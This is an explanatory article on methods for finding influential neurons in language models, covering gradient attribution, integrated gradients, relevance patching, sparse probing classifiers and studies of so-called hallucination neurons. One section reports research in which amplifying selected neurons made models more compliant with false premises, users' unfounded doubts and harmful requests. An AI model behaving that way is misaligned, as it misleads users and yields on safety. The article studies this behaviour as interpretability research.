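A five-token prompt gives Llama-3.1-8B about 2.3 million neuron activations, so patching each one separately takes about 2.3 million runs. For 300 prompt pairs, that is 688 million runs, or about 80 days at 100 runs per second. *AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) counts 2.7 billion activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers therefore estimate the effects first and use exact patching only on the highest-scoring neurons.

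### The first-order shortcut

The shortcut treats the logit difference *m* as a function of a single activation *v*. The gradient, ∂*m*/∂*v*, is the rate at which *m* changes as *v* changes. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the true curve with a straight line that has the same slope at the original activation. If *v*′ is the neuron's value on the counterfactual prompt, then

*m*(*v*′) ≈ *m*(*v*) + (*v*′ − *v*) × ∂*m*/∂*v*

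and the fall in the logit difference is

*m*(*v*) − *m*(*v*′) ≈ (*v* − *v*′) × ∂*m*/∂*v*

The right-hand side is the neuron's attribution score. If the neuron's activation is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the counterfactual, and the gradient is 0.4, the score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Swapping in the counterfactual value would therefore lower the logit difference by an estimated 0.6.

Neel Nanda described this method in 2022 under the name attribution patching. It saves compute because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds the gradients for all activations in one backward pass. Scoring all 2.3 million activations therefore takes only two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass.

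A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the prompts and the output depends on that activation. Unlike a raw activation, the score does not depend on the neuron's scale, because doubling the activation and halving the output vector also halves the gradient. When there is no counterfactual prompt, researchers can set *v*′ to zero. The score is then activation times gradient, which estimates the effect of zero ablation.

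### Where the straight line fails

The estimate uses only the slope at the original activation. Suppose the logit difference follows an S-shaped curve, *m* = 4 / (1 + e^(−6(*v* − 1))), which stays near 0 for low activations, climbs steeply around *v* = 1 and levels off near 4. At an activation of 2.0 the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of 0.06, so the estimated effect of lowering the activation to 0.5 is 1.5 × 0.06 = 0.09. The logit difference would really fall by 3.80, from 3.99 to 0.19. The neuron would therefore rank near the bottom despite its very large effect.

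Attention often saturates like this. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token barely reacts to a small change in its input, while a large change can redirect it. Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, corrects for this in the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes where to attend. It recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the straight-line estimate only for the computation after them. This changes only the scores of queries and keys, so it does not help rank MLP neurons.

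Their second repair addresses errors that arise because a neuron's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. The direct effect reaches the output through the residual stream, and the indirect effect passes through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

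AtP\* handles this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the results. If the indirect effect in the example runs through a single later layer of a 32-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, which raises the average from 0.01 to about 0.04. The neuron is then less likely to be missed, although the estimate is still below the true 0.10.

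Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in. The repair moved the three worst-missed neurons much closer to their true ranks. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is what cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so it must have been missed for another reason, perhaps because the effects along two indirect routes cancelled. The repair mattered less when they averaged scores over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another.

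They recommend patching neurons exactly, starting from the top of the list. This catches neurons with inflated scores but not neurons that the estimate missed. They therefore also patch random subsets of the remaining neurons to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, how large the biggest missed effect could be.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

Another repair for saturation is to measure the slope at several points between the two activations. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to score a network's inputs, does this. The version that Arora and colleagues used for neurons is

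score = (*v* − *v*′) × average gradient at *n* evenly spaced points from *v*′ to *v*

With ten points on the S-shaped curve above, the average gradient is 2.47 and the score is 3.71, close to the true effect of 3.80. As the number of points grows, the score for a single neuron approaches the true effect, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change.

The drawback is the extra compute, since Arora and colleagues needed ten backward passes for ten points. Another version changes the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, step by step from one prompt's values to the other's. All the activations then change together, so the gradients are taken while many neurons are partway between their values on the two prompts.

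### Freezing the nonlinear parts

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's output. The model runs forward as usual, but during the backward pass RelP holds some quantities constant at their values from the forward pass.

One of the quantities held constant is the divisor that each normalisation step uses to rescale the stream to a standard size. Doubling the whole stream leaves the rescaled vector unchanged, so the ordinary gradient assigns no effect to making everything larger, and the scores of the parts sum to zero. Freezing the divisor prevents this cancellation, so each part is scored for its own contribution.

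RelP also freezes the factor between 0 and 1 by which Swish multiplies a neuron's gate input *g*. Swish reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at *g* = −1.28, where its slope is zero. An ordinary gradient would therefore assign the input no effect, even though setting it to zero would change Swish(*g*) by about 0.28. With the factor frozen at 0.218, the estimated effect is −1.28 × 0.218 ≈ −0.28, which is correct.

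With that factor frozen, a gated neuron still multiplies its gate input by its up input, so multiplying each input by its gradient would count the activation twice. In the earlier example of a neuron with *g* = 2 and *u* = 1.5, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.64, but the two inputs would receive 2.64 each, or 5.28 in total. RelP therefore halves the gradient through each such product, so that each input receives 1.32. Arora and colleagues show that without this rule, an effect would double each time its path crossed a gated layer. After ten layers it would be 1,024 times too large.

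RelP freezes the attention pattern, so a head still passes information along but cannot change where it attends. This removes a source of unreliable gradients, but a neuron that affects the output only by redirecting a later head's attention gets a score of zero.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both shortcuts with exact patching on 100 indirect-object prompt pairs in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, and RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs. They added up the scores of all the coordinates in a layer's output, so they were testing how well each method ranks layers. Swapping a whole layer's output is a much larger change than swapping one neuron, and Nanda had suspected that the straight-line estimate would do worse on larger components. Attribution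 patching is therefore probably more accurate for single neurons than it was in this test.

### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on neurons. For each of the four agreement tasks, they averaged the scores over the training pairs and kept the highest-scoring activations in Llama-3.1-8B. They mean-ablated all the others and measured faithfulness and completeness on the held-out pairs. They repeated this for sets of different sizes.

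With integrated gradients, the sets of MLP activations were far smaller than sets of MLP outputs but still somewhat larger than sets of sparse-autoencoder features. RelP eliminated this difference between activations and features. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both scores, and the ranking took one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. For a five-token prompt, 200 is fewer than one in 10,000 of the available activations.

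The 200 neurons mainly carry the difference between singular and plural. They do not produce the verb by themselves, since the attention layers keep running and mean ablation preserves what the prompts share. The count also includes some neurons more than once, at different positions. In the task with "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 19 scored 0.15 at the subject, 0.04 at "near" and 0.09 at the last position.

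The positions and layers of the top neurons fit the pattern that layer patching tends to find. In a set of 500 neurons for that task, those at the subject and at the word "near" were mostly in middle layers. One of them, in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages. At the last position, the high-scoring neurons were mostly in late layers, and the highest-scoring of all, in layer 30, responds to the English word "it" and to singular nouns and pronouns in Russian. By contrast, when the researchers ranked coordinates of MLP outputs, the top scores clustered in the last two layers.

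The result also held without counterfactual prompts. When Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by activation times gradient on the original prompts alone, MLP activations still gave far smaller sets than MLP outputs, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. They also scored the connections among the top 1,000 neurons and found that it took about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8, so even a small set of neurons can be connected in complicated ways.

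Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had found a less encouraging result for agreement in Pythia-70M. Explaining half of the behaviour took about 1,500 neurons, while about 100 sparse-autoencoder features accounted for most of it. A different definition of a neuron may explain much of the gap between this result and that of Arora and colleagues. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed the set-up of an earlier study, and Arora and colleagues point out that such work had used MLP outputs as its neurons. The models also differ greatly in size, so the comparison cannot show whether the definition is responsible.

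### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues then applied RelP to the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can answer "Austin" in two steps, first getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had used learned features to trace this behaviour in another model, and Arora and colleagues wanted to see whether neurons would show the same steps.

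For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers scored each neuron by its contribution to the sum of the five highest logits and kept those that contributed at least 0.5 per cent. They excluded 12 neurons by hand, which left 257. They picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups, labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those in the earlier study.

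To test the six groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. All the groups except "state" changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. In a test on 50 such questions, they varied a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 and in most cases could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

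This is good evidence that a gradient ranking can find neurons that control an intermediate step, but weaker evidence that the 23 neurons are the mechanism. The researchers chose the neurons partly for their readable descriptions, and chose a separate multiplier for each group. Also, changing the answer by multiplying activations does not measure how much of the original answer depends on those neurons, whereas ablating everything else would.

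### Comparing rankings at every set size

A ranking may look good with 100 components and poor with 1,000, so comparing methods at one size can mislead. The circuit track of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, instead measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the set containing a fraction *k* of the connections, the two scores are

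CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. A method scores well on CPR by finding components that help the behaviour. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If faithfulness were 1.2 over half the range and 0.8 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, but CMD would be 0.2 because the circuit never matches the model.

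Integrated gradients over the inputs did best overall in the benchmark's original 2025 comparison. Arora and colleagues later added RelP for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average CMD over five tasks.

| Method | What it ranks | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | Connections | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching | Connections | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | Connections | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | Connections | 0.16 |
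| Integrated gradients | Whole components | 0.41 |
| Attribution patching | Whole components | 0.45 |
| Random scores | Connections | 0.74 |

RelP only ties with the simplest shortcut here, so its clear advantage on agreement may not hold in every setting. Rankings of whole components do badly partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing connections towards size whenever that component is included.

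Exact patching did not always give the best results either. On the indirect-object task, patching every connection separately gave a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in a small Qwen model, where integrated gradients over activations scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the Qwen score was poor because the exact method was so slow that they used too few examples. They also note that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

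These scores are only indirect evidence for neuron tracing, because the connections in the table run between attention heads and whole MLP layers rather than individual neurons. The integrals also give little weight to small sets. A ranking with zero faithfulness at every size up to 1 per cent and perfect faithfulness beyond that would have a CMD of about 0.01, better than any average in the table. The 200 agreement neurons are fewer than one in 10,000 activations, while the benchmark's smallest size is one in 1,000 connections. For finding a short list of neurons, faithfulness at the smallest sizes is a more useful measure than the area.

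### Recovering neurons that another method had found

Researchers can also test a ranking by checking whether it finds neurons they already have reason to think matter. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition, selecting them by the directions of their output vectors. The model reuses many of them for questions about hours, months and weekdays.

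In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of that layer by the absolute value of activation times gradient, averaged over 256 prompts of each type. They used the gradient of the log probability of the model's top answer. They then checked how many of the known neurons were among the top 40.

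| Type of question | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of numbers | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 77% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93% |

The layer has 14,336 neurons, so 40 random ones would include fewer than 0.1 of the 28 on average. The two different methods therefore agree far more than expected by chance. Still, the ranking missed 11 of the 28 addition neurons, and 23 of its top 40 were not among those 28. Some of those 23 may contribute to the answer in other ways, and others may have inflated scores. The test was also easier than a real search, because the researchers already knew which layer to look in.

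Shilov and colleagues also compared eight methods for scoring neurons. With each method, they took the top five neurons per layer on each of a million prompts and grouped neurons that often appeared together. They then counted the prompts on which at least one group passed ablation tests of necessity and sufficiency within some set of layers. As a baseline, they shuffled neurons between the groups.

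| Score | Prompts with a passing group |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top answer's log probability | 9.94% |
| Same, with standardised activations | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two answers | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
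| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

All three scores that ignored the gradient did slightly worse than shuffled groups. A neuron can be very active without affecting the prediction, and correcting for the length of its output vector barely helped. The differences among the top four scores are harder to interpret because the tests measured changes in the model's own predictions, which may favour scores based on the model's top answer over scores based on the token that actually came next.

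### Averaging over prompts and keeping the sign

A score from one prompt pair reflects both the neuron's role in the behaviour and the details of that pair, so it can vary considerably between pairs. Researchers therefore average scores over many pairs, and must decide how to treat negative ones. A score is positive when the neuron's original value supports the correct answer and negative when it works against it.

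If a neuron scores +0.6 on half the pairs and −0.6 on the other half, its signed average is zero, meaning no net help, but its average absolute score is 0.6, which shows that it is involved. A neuron that consistently signals "plural" scores positive on both plural and singular prompts, as long as the metric is always the correct verb minus the wrong one. On singular prompts, the activation difference and the gradient both change sign, so their product stays positive.

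Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging so that a neuron's large positive and negative effects don't cancel, but this also stops random errors from cancelling. If a neuron has no real effect but its estimates are off by 0.1 in either direction, its signed average over 300 pairs will typically be around 0.006, while its absolute average stays at 0.1. Many such neurons can rank above one with a small but consistent effect.

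In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied attribution patching to every MLP neuron at the last position of the prompt in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks, they summed each neuron's signed scores over all examples and kept only neurons with positive totals. The top 0.1 per cent was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

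They then replaced those neurons' activations with counterfactual values while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks from the same broad domain, such as language or physical reasoning, and by 2.5 points on tasks from other domains. Even the simplest shortcut therefore finds neurons with real effects in large models. But they tested each set of neurons as a whole, so the experiment does not show that the 100th neuron on a list matters more than the 1,000th.

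Keeping only neurons with positive scores suits finding what produces a behaviour. It leaves out neurons that suppress the behaviour, and omitting them can push faithfulness above 1. Such a set scores higher on CPR but worse on CMD, where the excess is an error. A ranking meant to reproduce what the model does has to include neurons with large effects of either sign.

### Neurons that matter only together

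All these scores estimate the effect of changing one neuron at a time, so they can miss neurons that can replace one another. Exact patching has the same limitation.

Shilov and colleagues studied six neurons, each in a different layer, that help Llama-3.1-8B choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". On 100 prompts, they ablated all other MLP neurons in those layers except four that are almost always important. They then tried every combination of the six and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction.

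| Neurons removed | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one of the six | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Of the six neurons, the one in layer 14 has the strongest effect by itself. Keeping it and removing the other five gives a divergence of 0.68. Yet removing only that neuron changes almost nothing. A ranking based on removing one neuron at a time would put all six at the bottom, although removing them together badly disrupts the prediction.

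This is partly because the metric, KL divergence, is flat around zero, so small changes in the logits barely affect it until they add up. The gradient of the answer's log probability can still reflect each neuron's small effect, which helps explain how the gradient ranking found the group. But when a group has completely saturated the output, the gradient of every member is also close to zero.

Not all groups behave this way. In a group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which kind of group they have found, so they need to ablate neurons jointly.

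Some methods consider many components at once. Mueller and colleagues tested one that learns which connections to keep by ablating many of them together during training. On the indirect-object task, it matched integrated gradients over the inputs in the two smallest models, with a CMD of 0.03 in each. It did worse on multiple-choice questions, with a CMD of 0.20 compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients. It also needed too much memory to run on the larger models.

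## Ranking neurons by how well they predict the behaviour

A gradient ranking needs a score that researchers can compute from the logits, and some behaviours have no convenient one. For instance, whether an answer is true depends on facts outside the model. But researchers can collect many answers, label each one true or false, and look for neurons whose activations differ between the two groups. This takes only forward passes and works for any behaviour that someone can label. However, it finds neurons that correlate with the behaviour, whether or not they contribute to it.

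### Difference in means

The simplest ranking of this kind scores each neuron separately:

score = | mean activation on examples with the behaviour − mean activation on examples without it |

When neurons are scored by the difference in their average activation, one that averages 1.8 on false answers and 1.1 on true ones scores 0.7. Because a neuron's scale is partly arbitrary, researchers often standardise the activations first or use a measure that ignores scale. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) ranks neurons by AUC, which here is the chance that a neuron is more active on a random false answer than on a random true one. It treats an AUC of 0.3 as equal to 0.7, since a neuron that is reliably less active on false answers is just as informative.

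The ranking depends heavily on the negative examples, which are those without the behaviour. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If the negative examples are names of people who are not politicians, the search can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. Using random words instead makes it hard to rule out a neuron for people, because few random words name anyone. In the labelled data, one neuron's activation predicted the titles of research papers almost perfectly, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which were too rare among the random negative examples to affect its score.

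### Why an L1 penalty keeps one neuron and drops its twin

When each neuron has its own score, the top of the list can fill up with neurons that all carry the same information. A linear classifier considers the neurons together. It gives neuron *j* a weight θⱼ, adds up the weighted activations, and converts the sum into a probability *p* that the example shows the behaviour. Researchers then rank the neurons by the size of their weights. To get a short list, many of them add an L1 penalty, so that training minimises

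−Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if example *i* shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The first part is small when the predictions match the labels. The second part adds a cost of λ for every unit of weight.

The L1 penalty grows at a constant rate of λ per unit of weight, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it lowers the prediction loss by more than λ per unit. An L2 penalty, λ Σⱼ θⱼ², adds almost nothing for very small weights, so nearly every neuron keeps a nonzero weight.

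Suppose neurons A and B carry the same signal, but B's activation is always 0.98 times A's. The classifier predicts well only if θ_A + 0.98 θ_B = 2. The weights in the three rows below all give the same predictions.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty ÷ λ | L2 penalty ÷ λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 2.04 |
| 0 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 4.16 |

With the L1 penalty, training puts all the weight on A and drops B, although B predicts the behaviour just as well. With the L2 penalty, training splits the weight almost equally between them. If A and B were exactly identical, every split would have the same L1 penalty and the choice would be arbitrary. In real data each neuron also has its own noise, so a slightly different sample of examples can make training keep B and drop A instead.

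The same happens in larger clusters of correlated neurons. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, describe this problem and propose combining the L1 and L2 penalties. The combination still sets many weights to zero but tends to keep or drop correlated predictors together. They also note that in linear regression, an L1 penalty can't select more predictors than there are examples. The number of neurons an L1 penalty selects therefore depends on λ and the amount of data as well as the model.

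Gurnee and colleagues warn that sparse classifiers can miss important neurons that are redundant in the data, so a weight of zero is not evidence that the model doesn't use a neuron. Finding all the important neurons requires repeatedly removing the selected ones and searching again.

### Accurate classifiers with poor rankings

A common way to check a ranking is to train a new classifier on only the top neurons and measure its accuracy. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be weak evidence, because random neurons can score almost as well. The classifiers predicted each word's part of speech from the internal values of BERT, an older language model. With 100 neurons chosen by L1 weights or by difference in means, accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for 100 random neurons. The gap was larger with 30 neurons, where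 the chosen ones reached at least 0.91 and the random ones 0.81.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated classifier quality from ranking quality. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half of them, one type of classifier did better with a random or even reversed ranking than another type did with its own best ranking.

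They also tested whether the model uses the top-ranked units. They shifted those units from their usual values for one grammatical category towards their usual values for another, and counted how often the predicted word changed in that respect alone, as when "sleeps" becomes "slept". For Spanish gender in an early layer, shifting 50 units chosen by difference in means produced such a change in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for 50 units chosen by classifier weights. Difference in means usually gave the least accurate classifiers but did best in this test. But the test was biased towards it, because the researchers moved each unit by a multiple of its difference in means. The units were also coordinates of whole layers' outputs, so the comparison may not hold for MLP neurons.

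### The H-Neurons study

In December 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used an L1 classifier to look for neurons associated with hallucination, which is when a model produces plausible but false statements. They studied six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and proceeded as follows:

1. They sampled ten answers to each question from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance.
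2. They had GPT-4o mark the tokens that stated the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is".
3. At each token, they calculated every neuron's contribution relative to the output of its layer: |activation| × length of output vector ÷ length of the layer's whole MLP output.
4. They averaged each neuron's contributions over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens.
5. They trained the classifier to output 1 for the answer tokens of false answers and 0 for everything else, meaning the answer tokens of true answers and the other tokens of both kinds.
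6. They kept the neurons with positive weights and called them H-Neurons.

If a neuron has an activation of −2.6 and an output vector of length 0.5, and its layer's output has length 26, its contribution is 2.6 × 0.5 / 26 = 0.05. Dividing by the length of the layer's output makes neurons in different layers comparable. But the formula discards the activation's sign, so it doesn't distinguish a neuron that adds its output vector from one that subtracts it.

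The researchers chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This favoured sets of neurons that could be suppressed without making the model's answers worse.

The selected sets were very small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the published proportion is equivalent to about nine of the model's 458,752 neurons. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, with the accuracy for an equal number of random neurons in brackets. NQ-Open contains general questions, BioASQ biomedical ones, and the last column covers questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine.

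| Model | Selected per 100,000 neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78% (62%) | 72% (56%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81% (61%) | 71% (57%) | 70% (53%) | 87% (57%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 77% (62%) | 71% (60%) | 71% (56%) | 72% (57%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 84% (65%) | 69% (59%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70% (56%) | 63% (53%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
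| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 83% (68%) | 67% (59%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

The selected neurons did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, although the classifiers were trained only on TriviaQA. It is less clear what these neurons detect. The researchers kept only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers, so the true and false answers used in training came from different questions. Anything that separates easy questions from hard ones could therefore help the classifier. For example, a neuron that responds to obscure names would predict false answers without helping to produce them.

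Gao and colleagues then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models went along with four kinds of prompt: questions with a false premise, passages containing false information, a user's unfounded doubts about a correct answer, and harmful requests. They did not measure how often the models stated false facts. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Some trends reversed as the factor increased. For example, Gemma-3-4B gave in to the user's doubts more often at first, then less often.

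They conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. Suppressing and amplifying the neurons had opposite effects, so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation. But they don't describe scaling random neurons for comparison, which would have tested this directly.

The classifiers were also tested, unchanged, on the base models, which have not yet been trained on instructions and conversations. The AUC was above chance for all six models on three datasets, and exceeded 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. In most of the models, later training changed the weights of the selected neurons less than those of the average neuron. Both findings suggest that the predictive signal arises in pre-training. They do not show whether the neurons affect what a base model writes, because the scaling experiments used only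 the instruction-trained versions.

### The re-examination of September 2026

Nine months later, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. Their analysis separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Detection: the neurons' activations predict the behaviour on new examples.
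- Control: changing the neurons changes the behaviour, and does so more than changing other neurons would.
- Localisation: these particular neurons encode the behaviour, and others could not take their place on the list.

The detection result replicated in both Gemma and MedGemma. Classifiers using between two and nine neurons reached an AUC of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open in Gemma, and slightly less in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues say this exceeds the original result on the first two datasets, but they compare the amount by which AUC exceeds 0.5 with the original's gain in accuracy over random neurons, which is a different quantity.

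They tested localisation with several diagnostics. The table shows three of them for Gemma. The TriviaQA column comes from a separate run that selected ten neurons.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Selected neurons with a close correlate outside the set | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average overlap between resampled selections | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of the set also ranked highest with an L2 penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% |

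The first diagnostic checks whether the selection left out neurons whose contributions correlate closely with those of selected neurons. For each selected neuron, the researchers found the unselected neuron with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. They counted a correlation stronger than 0.7 as close. If more than about 30 per cent of the selected neurons had such a close partner, they treated that as a warning sign. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had one. It would help to know how many randomly picked neurons have such a partner, because if nearly all do, almost any selection would fail this check.

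For the second, they refitted the classifier on five random resamples of the training data and compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of ten that share six neurons score 6/14, or 0.43. The selections for all three datasets scored below the threshold of 0.7. Yet two random sets of ten from Gemma's 348,160 neurons would almost never share one, so the selections were far from arbitrary. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found nearly the same average, 0.467, when they repeated the fit with different random seeds, and cited it as evidence of a genuine signal. Both interpretations can be correct, because a signal can be real without belonging to one particular set of neurons.

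The third diagnostic replaces the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty and checks whether the same neurons rank highest. Cavus and colleagues set the warning level at an overlap below 50 per cent, and the highest overlap was 25 per cent. Correlated clusters would produce this result, because under L2 the members of a large cluster share the weight, so each one can rank below an isolated neuron that carries less information. The third diagnostic therefore adds only limited evidence beyond the first.

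Another diagnostic is to compare the selected neurons across datasets and models. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and no neuron appeared in all three. One neuron in layer 16 was selected for TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and for BioASQ in MedGemma, which makes it a good candidate for further tests. The classifiers transferred better than the lists of neurons. One trained on NQ-Open had an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ even though the two selections shared no neurons, so different neurons can evidently carry much of the same signal.

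The remaining diagnostic concerns control. The researchers suppressed the selected neurons and, for comparison, equally many random neurons from the same layers.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed | Selected neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% | 49.0% |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% | 46.7% |

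Suppressing the selected neurons lowered the models' accuracy more than suppressing random ones did, and both drops were statistically significant. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons matter more than random ones, but the evidence is thin because they tested significance against the unchanged model, not against the model with random neurons suppressed. In Gemma, suppressing random neurons caused a drop more than half as large as suppressing the selected ones.

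The direction of the change is also surprising, because if the neurons help to produce false answers, suppressing them should raise accuracy, or at least not lower it. The models may have refused more often, as the over-compliance account would predict, and the scoring counts a refusal as incorrect. Another possibility is that suppression slightly damaged the models' general abilities, which the researchers did not test. Both would lower accuracy, so accuracy alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

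### When prediction is enough

A detector that flags answers likely to be false needs only the first of the three claims. It doesn't matter whether the neurons cause the errors or whether others would work equally well. Vankadaru and colleagues found that the choice of neurons stops mattering once the set is large enough. They predicted false answers to medical questions from the activations of a single layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Llama-3.1-8B, their best classifier had an AUC of 0.863. With 500 random neurons the AUC was 0.859, which was better than with all the neurons in the layer (0.815). Across four models, selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the advantage was gone by about 300. The H-Neurons study compared its selected neurons with equally small random sets, so its random baseline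 was easy to beat.

A detector has to work on the material where people will use it. Vaddi and Vaddi trained L1 classifiers in six domains, including trivia, law, finance and computer code, and tested each in all six. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. One classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so its predictions were mostly backwards. Transfer across domains looks worse here than in the two H-Neurons studies, but those used only factual questions with short answers. Several of Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks ask the model to pick a category, such as whether code is vulnerable, and a wrong choice there may have little in common with an invented fact.

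A neuron's ability to predict a behaviour is weak evidence that changing the neuron will change the behaviour, and experiments that test this have had mixed results. When Vaddi and Vaddi set their selected neurons to zero in three models, the rate of false answers changed by only 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Vankadaru and colleagues tried to reduce false answers in 16 combinations of model and dataset, but changing the selected neurons worked hardly better than changing random ones.

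Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had more success with invented references in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used an elastic net with stability selection, which repeats the fit on many subsamples and keeps the neurons that it selects often. This makes the selection less arbitrary than a single L1 fit. Suppressing these neurons made the references more accurate, amplifying them made the references less accurate, and ablating random neurons brought no improvement. Looking for separate neurons for each part of a reference, such as the author names or the year, may have helped, since classifiers trained on the residual stream for one part performed near chance on the others.

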